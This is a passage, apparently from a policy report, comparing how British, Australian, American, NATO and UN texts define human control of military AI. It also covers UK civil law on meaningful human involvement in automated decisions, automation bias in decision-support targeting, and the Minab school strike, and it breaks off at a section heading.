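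This settles who answers for a system, but not how much that person must know for blame to be fair, which is the harder question in the 2022 study. Unlike the British duty holder, the Accountable Officer has no express instruction to refuse a system that allows too little control. The officer must ensure that the control model is "appropriate", and the examples range from a human in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which both partners are machines. The department does not explain where a person would fit into that arrangement or when it would be acceptable.

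For weapons, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when an Article 36 review is needed. The policy sets no limits on area, time or type of target. It calls for provisions in case a system fails. These might include a way to switch the system off, but the policy does not expressly require one.

### The power to switch it off

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "responsible" principle requires staff to exercise "appropriate" judgement and care, which is no more exact than the British wording. The "governable" principle deals with control. It requires engineers to build systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

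NATO's members agreed on six principles in October 2021, one of them governability. Its wording follows the American clause closely but is looser about what people must be able to do when a system behaves in unintended ways. They must be able to take steps, and disengaging or deactivating the system is given only as an example. An ally could argue that restricting the system to a smaller area would be enough. NATO also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", which the American clause does not, but it doesn't define "appropriate".

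The five British principles contain no equivalent of NATO's principle on shutting systems down. The nearest British rules, in JSP 936, require staff to halt or withdraw a system that is causing serious harm or behaving outside acceptable bounds. These rules govern how the organisation acts and do not require engineers to build a shutdown switch. As a NATO member, the UK endorsed the alliance's principles eight months before publishing its own. It therefore has a political commitment to something like a shutdown rule, but a project team working only from the five British principles would not learn of it.

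The difference would matter for the radar-hunting munition in the earlier example, which searches for two hours and has no radio link. The British principles require the team to record that nobody can recall it, while the American principle would require the team to explain how anyone could disengage it. The team might reply that the munition can detect a fault and abort by itself. An advisory board's 2019 draft of the American principles expressly allowed "human or automated" disengagement, but the department's final text does not specify who or what has to do it.

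A shutdown rule has limits, however. It applies only to unintended behaviour. If a commander sends the munition over a town and it destroys a radar beside a clinic, it has behaved as intended and the rule does not apply. Someone also has to notice a fault in time, which may be harder than stopping the system when there are 17 vehicles on the screen. Switching off a ship's defences during an attack can be dangerous, even just after an error. But a tester can check whether a system stops on command, and few other clauses in these documents are as clear.

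### Directive 3000.09

American rules on autonomous weapons are in a separate document, Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such judgement is different from control of the weapon. A commander who decides to launch a munition against the radars in a certain area has exercised judgement, even if nobody can influence the munition after launch.

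The rest of the directive is more demanding. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit what the commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or seek further instructions. A weapon with no limit on time or area would therefore have a design defect, which settles part of what the British weapons policy leaves open. The directive does not specify how long the time or how large the area may be.

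Senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces field them. Exceptions include certain defensive weapons under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. In Britain the project's own risk rating determines the level of approval it needs, but a low rating would not exempt an American project from review.

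The 2020 principles and the directive probably remain in force, since the department does not appear to have formally withdrawn either, but their position is weaker than it was. In January 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced an AI strategy that shifted the emphasis to speed and lethality. The strategy mandated "any lawful use" of AI and directed staff to remove barriers to rapid deployment. An official following that order could easily see the two-stage review as a barrier. The law of armed conflict does not expressly require an off switch or a senior review, so "any lawful use" would not by itself impose either. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can also grant more waivers or rewrite it without asking Congress.

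### The draft rules in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2023 their expert group concluded that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, to draft the elements of a possible instrument.

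The main disagreement was over when people must exercise control. In a consultation reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can exercise control beforehand. The British ministry settled this choice between live supervision and operating limits for itself in 2022.

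The UN expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could be exercised in advance. A person within a responsible chain of command had to assess the legal obligations. Those responsible also had to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon could make by itself.

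For the radar-hunting munition, the draft would have called on a state to limit the type of target (enemy air-defence radars), the duration (two hours), the area (a square 20 kilometres on each side) and the number of attacks (one). This improves on the British text, which requires suitable limits without listing them, but the draft contained no figures and said only that states "should" set the limits. The munition would meet the draft's standard over a desert. Over a town, that would depend on whether the commander could "adequately" anticipate the effects, a judgement much like the one the British duty holder has to make.

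By July 2026 the drafters had dropped a rule restricting these weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the change in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but not once it returns to civilian use in the afternoon, and a weapon that is still searching may not detect the change. The draft also still lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted one because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The ban would make the Ukrainian drone illegal when it searches for infantry, while the radar hunter would satisfy both rules.

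The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after a final week of bargaining. Austria complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from a South Korean news magazine, reports that the removed text included phrases on human control and protection, and Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, also writes that control was diluted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less critical, saying that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

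Some requirement of control survived, since the chair described one when presenting the report, but the order of the words may have changed. The Red Cross had quoted the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", while the chair and the Turkish delegation both spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses the second order, "human" no longer clearly describes the control, and a state might argue that software can provide it. The December list of limits is therefore best read as what the group was considering late in the talks, since states may not have agreed to all of it in the end.

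They also left room for different readings of the text. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated on the day of adoption that the text should not require "constant direct human control" and did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. This position is close to the British ministry's own policy.

The group's definition of an autonomous weapon fits British policy less well. As the chair explained it, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A frigate's interceptor system would count because it has an automatic mode, even if the captain normally approves each shot. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as radars, also counts, but one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the attackers apparently does not. Under the British definition of "fully autonomous", a weapon's status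 depends on how people use it. The UK still joined the consensus on the group's working definition, which an outsider could apply by examining the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question in its subtitle of whether this was consensus without agreement.

### The British position and the November decision

In September the UK "warmly" welcomed the report and called for a new mandate within the CCW that could "command broad support", but did not call for binding rules. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the UK did not back the request. Several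 of its closest military allies did, so NATO membership does not explain the UK's decision.

Russia had told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. The United States also largely preferred to leave controls to individual states. Britain wanted broad support, but the body works by consensus, so sufficient support has to include Russia's.

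The review conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they have two years to propose binding or optional rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement".

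That seems too harsh, because governments have for the first time agreed to develop rules and already have a text to work from. But Tegmark is right about the incentives. A state that dislikes a limit on duration or area can wait, and nothing obliges it to accept one at the end of the two years. Until then, only existing law and the ministry's own limits bind a British commander.

| | Who decides on human control | What must be limited in advance | Is shutdown required? | Who enforces it |
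|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2022 principles and JSP 936 | The ministry, case by case; a duty holder accepts the risk | Operating limits where nobody supervises live; no list or sizes | Not in the principles; staff must withdraw a system that misbehaves | The ministry |
| Australia, 2026 policy | The Accountable Officer for the current stage | Nothing specific; controls in proportion to risk | Not expressly; only provisions for failure | The department; parliamentary committees and the auditor-general can investigate |
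| United States, 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice; commanders judge each use | Time and area, to fit the commander's intentions | Yes, for unintended behaviour | The department, which can waive the review |
| NATO, 2021 principles | Each member state | Nothing specific | Partly; shutdown is one example of a step | Each member state |
| UN talks, December 2025 draft | Each state, through its chain of command | Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Not settled | Nobody yet; a protocol would bind only states that joined it |

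## Human control of automated decisions in civil government

Parliament wrote a test of "meaningful human involvement" into British data protection law while governments at the UN argued over what human control of a weapon requires. Since February 2026 the test has applied to important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit or visa or how much tax they owe. Central departments must also publish records of the algorithms that influence such decisions. Both rules have large gaps, but outsiders can use them more easily than the five defence principles.

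### What control means for an applicant

Suppose a council's software reads applications for housing support, gives each a fraud score from 0 to 100, and recommends refusing any that score above 80. An official sees the recommendation and sends a refusal letter. For the applicant, human control means the official could have looked at the case and decided otherwise, the letter gives a reason, and someone independent can overturn the refusal.

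English judges developed rules on most of this long before departments used AI. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales explained how those rules apply to software. If a statute gives a decision to a particular official, a department cannot assume it may hand the decision to a machine. If the official has discretion, they must stay open to unusual cases, which a fixed score may not allow for. An official who follows the score without thinking may be acting unlawfully, much like the home secretary who, in an earlier case, acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

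Sales suggests that a department could lawfully use such software if the human decision-maker exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. Sales thinks today's AI seems poorly suited to some judgements, such as whether a person is of good character.

Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, although a statute or the demands of fairness may create one. An official may be unable to explain a fraud score that comes from a neural network, and courts are wary of reasons that a department produces after the decision.

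Benefit claimants and taxpayers can usually appeal to a tribunal, which can look at the facts again. Otherwise the main remedy is judicial review, in which a court checks whether a decision was lawful but does not normally remake it. Someone challenging an algorithm may need its code, an expert to explain it, and the money to arrange all this within a short deadline. Sales considers it an open question whether they would have to prove that the entire system is flawed.

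Few people would bring such a challenge over a few hundred pounds of housing support, so organisations are more likely to do so. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, announced a victory over a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk. The Home Office agreed to stop using it. The law may also change. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has made automated decisions in the public sector one of its ten new projects.

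### The CDEI's call for transparency

A right to challenge an algorithm is of little use to people who don't know that one was used in a decision about them. The CDEI recommended a remedy in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (November 2020), which the government had commissioned in 2018. The review covered policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. The CDEI chose these sectors because they involve significant decisions about individuals, a history of biased decisions and growing use of algorithms.

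Bias is hard to see from a single case. An applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter that the council's software turns down people from one neighbourhood twice as often as people from another. To find the bias, somebody has to know that the software exists and compare many of its decisions.

The CDEI therefore called for a mandatory duty of transparency on all public bodies whose algorithms have a "significant influence on significant decisions" about individuals. This includes software that only advises, like the council's. The bodies would have to publish how they decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, how they used it and how they tried to ensure fair treatment, according to Global Government Forum's *UK review urges mandatory transparency on use of algorithms in public sector* (2020). In a later presentation, the CDEI (2021) noted that government already publishes its caseworkers'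 manuals, and argued that openness improves quality and that individual teams find it hard to be open on their own.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard followed in November 2021. The government piloted it with central departments, police forces and regulators, producing the first six reports, according to OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public sector innovation. In February 2024 ministers announced that central departments would have to use the standard.

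That duty now extends to some arm's-length bodies, but the rest of the public sector is only encouraged to publish records. Policing and local government, two of the four sectors in the CDEI's review, are therefore largely not bound by the duty. The council in the example could use its fraud score without publishing a record.

### What a record contains

The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies, divides the record for each algorithmic tool into two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, which should explain what the tool does, how it works, why the organisation introduced it and how it fits into the wider decision. The second is for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. It gives the job title of the senior person accountable for the tool, who should ideally answer for how staff use it as well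 as for the technical work. Other fields cover what people decide and review, what training they need and how someone affected can appeal. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

One published record describes a tool for the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps departments prevent fraud. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the tool uses GPT, a type of language model, to draft fraud risk assessments from a defined set of source documents. Staff at the authority and in outside teams can then work from the draft.

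The word "draft" implies that a person finishes the assessment, but it does not show how much control that person has. An editor who only corrects what is on the page will not notice a risk that the model left out. To be useful, the field on human review would have to state who compares the draft with the source documents and what they look for. The training field also matters, because an experienced fraud investigator is more likely than a new recruit to spot an omission. The tool does not decide anyone's claim, so a missed risk would affect the public only indirectly, perhaps by leading a department to check the wrong claims.

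According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the government says that wherever civil servants use algorithms to make decisions faster, the records also describe the role of trained staff. These are departments' own descriptions of how the process is supposed to work. They would be better evidence of human control if each gave the share of recommendations that officials reject.

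Departments may also withhold information under exemptions based on those in freedom of information law. The guidance advises caution where publishing could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the system. Under the guidance, publishing a record with some fields redacted is better than publishing none. If even the tool's existence must stay secret, the guidance recommends that the department complete a record and keep it internally.

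### How many records there are

The register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the draft impact assessment in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. They included tools for scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims, finding other welfare fraud, choosing which taxpayers to investigate and enforcing child maintenance. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

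The article also reports that the government met its own target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools that departments had identified by March of that year. This is real progress from the first six. But the target covered only tools that departments themselves had identified as in scope, and it left out their associated public bodies. Calculating a compliance rate from the 125 records would require knowing how many tools should have records.

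There are signs that the total is much larger. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found in a 2024 survey that few government bodies had deployed AI widely but that 70% were piloting or planning to use it. The Department for Work and Pensions has used various digital tools since about 2022, but *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, reports that their full extent is not publicly known. The department's decisions matter more than most because they affect whether millions of people can pay their rent. It expects algorithms that detect Universal Credit fraud to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, so it has a strong incentive to use more of them.

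### The AI Playbook

The AI Playbook (UK Government, 2025), published in February, gives civil servants ten principles, the fourth of which is to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". People must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, and teams must plan how someone can intervene. Where users need an instant answer, as from a chatbot, people can exercise control at other stages. The team tests the tool thoroughly before launch, checks it regularly afterwards, and gives users a way to report a problem and prompt a human review.

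The British weapons policy allows a similar shift from live supervision to limits that people set in advance, but the ministry's example is missile defence rather than the Playbook's chatbot. The fourth principle does not explain what to do when a decision is both high-risk and too fast for review, a problem the navy faces.

The Playbook is stricter about services that affect someone's legal status or rights. In these services, AI may only support a decision, and a human must make it. But the Playbook bases this rule on an article of data protection law that Parliament has since replaced, and the rule is now stricter than the law requires.

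The Playbook is guidance, so breaking it is not in itself unlawful. However, Sales notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes held the state to its own policy on how it will decide applications. A claimant might try to use the Playbook in this way, although a general guide to AI is probably not specific enough for that.

Civil government also has an advisory panel, with 8 to 12 outside members who each give an hour or two a month. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), the panel may examine individual projects unless they are classified above "official-sensitive", but projects do not normally need its review and ministers need not follow its advice. It therefore has roughly the same standing as the MOD's ethics panel.

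### The legal test

Until 2026, the UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, banned organisations from using software alone to make legally important decisions about people, with some exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the ban with "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026).

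The safeguards apply to a "significant decision" based on personal data if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act requires "information about decisions" but does not use the word "reasons", so the person might learn that software refused them without learning exactly why.

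A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Software alone may make a significant decision based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. This protects many disability claimants from fully automated decisions, but a government could pass a law authorising them.

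The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement. It only requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things about someone). Ministers can declare by regulation that human involvement in a particular kind of case is or is not meaningful, and could in principle count a glance at a screen as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, whereas the MOD can rewrite JSP 936 without outside approval.

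If an official is meaningfully involved in refusing housing support, the applicant loses the right to these four safeguards but can still use the ordinary appeal. The test therefore creates an incentive for departments to give a person real control, or just to say that they have, because either can reduce their duties. The ICO observes that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, which keeps them outside the rules. In research on AI adopters, 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and automation bias makes human checking a weak guarantee.

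### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The ICO published its reading of the test as a draft on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that the person involved should do or have, and says that the list is not exhaustive:

- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
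- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

An official must review every decision before the council applies it, while the official can still change it. If the official checks only one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are fully automated, even though the council could truthfully say that a human reviews its system's work. Typing in the applicant's data is not enough, and neither is having designed the software, because designers finish long before a particular person applies. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

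In the ICO's example of human involvement that does count, a manager warns an employee about lateness. A clocking-in system flags the employee after a set number of late arrivals, but the manager reviews the data before deciding to send the warning. The employee can tell who made the decision and can give that person a reason for the lateness, such as a train strike.

One part of the draft could exempt a good deal of automation. The ICO does not treat software as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A council might argue that its software does the same when it refuses everyone whose savings exceed a fixed limit. That seems right for the rule itself, but the software could still wrongly refuse someone it has matched to another person's bank account. The exemption does not cover the fraud score, because it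 evaluates the applicant.

The draft guidance is not legally binding, though the law it interprets is. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes policing and the intelligence services because separate parts of the law cover them.

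### The security exemptions

For police and other law enforcement bodies, the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as amended, uses the same test of meaningful human involvement but protects people only against adverse decisions. The four safeguards normally apply. A force may withhold them if it needs to do so for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
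- to avoid harming the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of criminal penalties;
- to protect public security;
- to safeguard national security;
- to protect other people's rights and freedoms.

The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. If software alone picked out a suspect for surveillance, for example, telling the suspect would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. A person would review the decision without the suspect's knowledge, so the suspect could not correct an error such as a wrong address.

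The intelligence services have a looser test. Under the 2025 Act, their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside the rule if an analyst could have rejected the recommendation but never opened it. The MOD's second principle has a similar weakness, since it requires only the ability to exercise human judgement.

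The articles that govern benefits, visas and tax contain no security exemption. However, section 26 of the 2018 Act lets an organisation set aside most individual rights under the UK GDPR, including those in these articles, where that is required to safeguard national security or for "defence purposes". Because the exemption depends on need, it does not cover everything the MOD does. A technician whose next posting depends on the ministry's redeployment software would therefore start with the same rights as any other employee, and the ministry would have to justify setting them aside.

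### Where the two systems differ

| | A person refused a benefit | A person harmed by a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A decision letter; information about the decision if it was fully automated | A warning of attack where circumstances permit |
| Chance to respond | Can give their side and ask for a human | None in practice before the attack |
| Human control | Must be meaningful, or the four safeguards apply | "Context-appropriate" involvement, as the ministry judges it |
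| Remedy | Reconsideration, usually a tribunal, and judicial review | Possible investigation or legal claim afterwards |

The laws of war require an attacker to give civilians effective advance warning when circumstances permit. The attacker tells people to leave but does not invite them to dispute the choice of target, for example by explaining that a radar belongs to a weather station. No court can reverse a strike, whereas a tribunal can restore a claimant's housing support with back payments, although the claimant may have lost the flat in the meantime.

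Checking a decision beforehand matters more when the harm is permanent, yet the civil rules on this are stricter than the military ones. The ICO does not count design work as human involvement, and wants a person to review each decision while they can still change it. Under a similar rule, the launch of the radar-hunting munition in the earlier example would count as a human decision, but the choice of which radar to destroy would not. The MOD accepts the limits that people set before launch as a form of control.

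Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a frigate's crew cannot delay their response to an incoming missile in the way a council can delay a refusal for a day until somebody has read the file. But planned attacks allow more time. In Ekelhof's account of the F-16 mission, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had all examined the target before the pilot took off. When software recommends targets for attacks like this, there is usually time for each one to be reviewed by a trained person who has the authority to reject it. The ICO expects a similar review before a council turns down an application for housing support.

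## When a person approves but does not control

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. An officer using one can have the training and authority to reject a target and still approve nearly every one that appears on the screen, because the software has largely determined the decision by then. Rules written for autonomous weapons mostly leave out these systems because a human approves each attack.

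### How the choice narrows

Suppose an artillery headquarters uses software that combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted radio signals. In an hour it finds 600 objects that might be targets. It discards 560, ranks the other 40 and shows an officer the top one, with a picture, the label "command post", a confidence score of 91% and a button to approve the strike.

The officer cannot reconsider the 560 discarded objects. More seriously, the officer may not see things near the target that the software was not built to detect, such as a queue outside a bakery. The British principle of understanding applies because the officer needs to know what the software leaves out. The principle on bias and harm also applies, because engineers may have trained the software on footage with few bakeries.

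The ranking is harder to notice. Somebody decided, probably years earlier, that the software should list the targets of greatest military value first. An officer who cared equally about keeping strikes away from homes would want a different order. Ranking by military value alone leaves out harm to civilians, so the principle of human-centricity applies here.

The software also determines how quickly the officer must decide. If it produces a new recommendation every two minutes, an officer who spends ten minutes on one will find five more waiting. The principle of responsibility applies here, because people have little control over decisions they have no time to think about. Reliability matters too, because testing the software alone shows little about how well it and the officer perform together at that speed.

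Even an officer with doubts may have no good way to act on them. The screen might not show the picture's date or a second opinion. The officer can still refuse, but needs a reason to, and most of the evidence is inside the software. The responsibility principle applies most directly to this step, because an officer who cannot question the output has little ability to judge the outcome.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

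Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two technologies for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Decision-support systems are reportedly already used in the second and third, and can also help with the fourth.

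Another difference is that an autonomous weapon picks the specific target itself, whereas decision-support software suggests one and a person decides whether to attack it.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output as true and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision-support systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

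This is a useful way to see the problem, but it fits false alarms better than omissions. An officer can disregard the label "command post", but will find it much harder to allow for a bakery queue that is missing from the screen, because nothing prompts the officer to wonder about it. Blanchard and Bruun recognise that incomplete information can distort a decision, and point out that these systems are meant to simplify the picture of the battlefield. So the omission may be a result of the design rather than a fault. In that case, the remedy has to come earlier, when a team decides what the software must always show.

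The distinction between the two technologies can also disappear in use. Like the frigate's interceptors described earlier, the American Patriot air-defence missile can switch from manual to automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias could have the same effect without anyone changing the mode. If an operator passively approves every recommendation, a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice.

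One example is Habsora, or "the Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. A person formally authorises each strike, but the process is reportedly built to move quickly from recommendation to attack. How dangerous such an arrangement is depends on the surroundings, whether the software connects directly to a weapon, and who may authorise what. A direct connection saves time but removes a stage at which somebody might notice a mistake.

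The law is also less settled for decision support, because it is unclear how far the duty to carry out an Article 36 review covers software that only informs an attack. The Red Cross argues that the duty applies when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how people use weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"*, an article from February 2026, distinguishes decision support that processes intelligence from decision support that nominates targets. The distinction matters for safeguards because an error in processing intelligence can pass through several people before it reaches the person who approves a strike, and by then it may look like an established fact.

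### How readily people accept a wrong answer

If harm depends on a person accepting a false output, it matters how often people do so. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or an ally. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to say whether it was an enemy or an ally and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs.

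The robot's opinions were random, yet participants reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed with them. This lowered their accuracy from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones.

The participants were not trained analysts and nobody's life was at stake, so the figures may not apply in a military headquarters. The participants also could not look at the evidence again. Someone with a hazy memory might reasonably defer to another observer who seems competent, and the participants' mistake was to treat this one as competent. But an officer who gets a label and a score without the original video is in much the same position.

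In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested who is most prone to over-relying on AI, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance by giving them confidence in a system before they learn how it fails.

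### Ways to disagree

On 3 December 2025, Blanchard presented the SIPRI paper to the ministry's advisory ethics panel. Earlier that day, while discussing the ministry's policy, panel members had warned that AI might reduce people's opportunities to meaningfully influence a system's output. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, they wanted an emphasis on establishing ways for a human to disagree with the machine.

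The minutes don't describe any ways to check the software's output. The artillery officer might have a button that opens the original video and shows its date. A second analyst might also examine the site before seeing the software's label, since someone who has read "command post" will tend to see one. If the officer's superiors measure performance by the number of targets approved per shift, the officer will learn not to use either check.

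Members also called traceability a key concept, and suggested that future doctrine look at how to track many smaller actions informed by different AI systems, and how people have checked them. This is difficult. For example, one program might label a building as a barracks from five-year-old pictures. A second might detect military radio signals nearby and raise the building's priority, and a third might recommend a missile. Three people might each approve one of these outputs, and all three approvals could be reasonable on the information available, even though nobody has looked at the building itself for five years.

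A record attached to the target could show when a person last examined it and what they looked at, but an officer in a hurry may not read the record. It would probably be safer for the software to withhold any target whose evidence is older than a set limit until somebody checks it again.

The panel noted that AI used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. It also discussed how the standard for human judgement may slowly change if legal and ethical checks increasingly run through systems designed around machine requirements. People may come to regard a nominal check as a proper one. This danger is speculative, but reviewing one system at a time would not detect it.

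Members also wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. This is a fair point, because a tired analyst with a paper map can also miss a school, and software could mark every known school and hospital near a target. The same headquarters could therefore use AI both to propose targets and to find reasons to reject them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, names at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. Early reports put the death toll at about 175.

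The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, although the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. A preliminary military investigation concluded in March that American forces had carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Airwars notes that by June the United States had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. KEYT reported in July that, according to lawmakers, the officer leading the inquiry had submitted a first version in April and Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had kept it since.

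In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) adds that the mission thought American forces had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. They may still not have known it was a school. The crime in the passage Anzalone quotes is "launching an indiscriminate attack", which is compatible with aiming accurately at a misidentified building.

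#### Old data, review time and Maven

Old target data is the best-supported explanation for the bombing of an Iranian girls' school, though not an official finding. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports indications that American forces may have relied on such data. The school stood next to a military compound, behind a wall painted with bright murals. Anyone who searched for it could have found years of online material, including dozens of photographs of pupils.

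A more serious allegation is that commanders knew the data was old. Three unnamed sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, the people involved were able to disagree and did, but it had no effect.

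Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing this target. The claim that reviewers had too little time is based on the pace of the whole campaign.

The role of AI is the most disputed part. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's support for the opening attack is therefore well established. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes this. When journalists asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation,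 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

#### The reply that the errors were human

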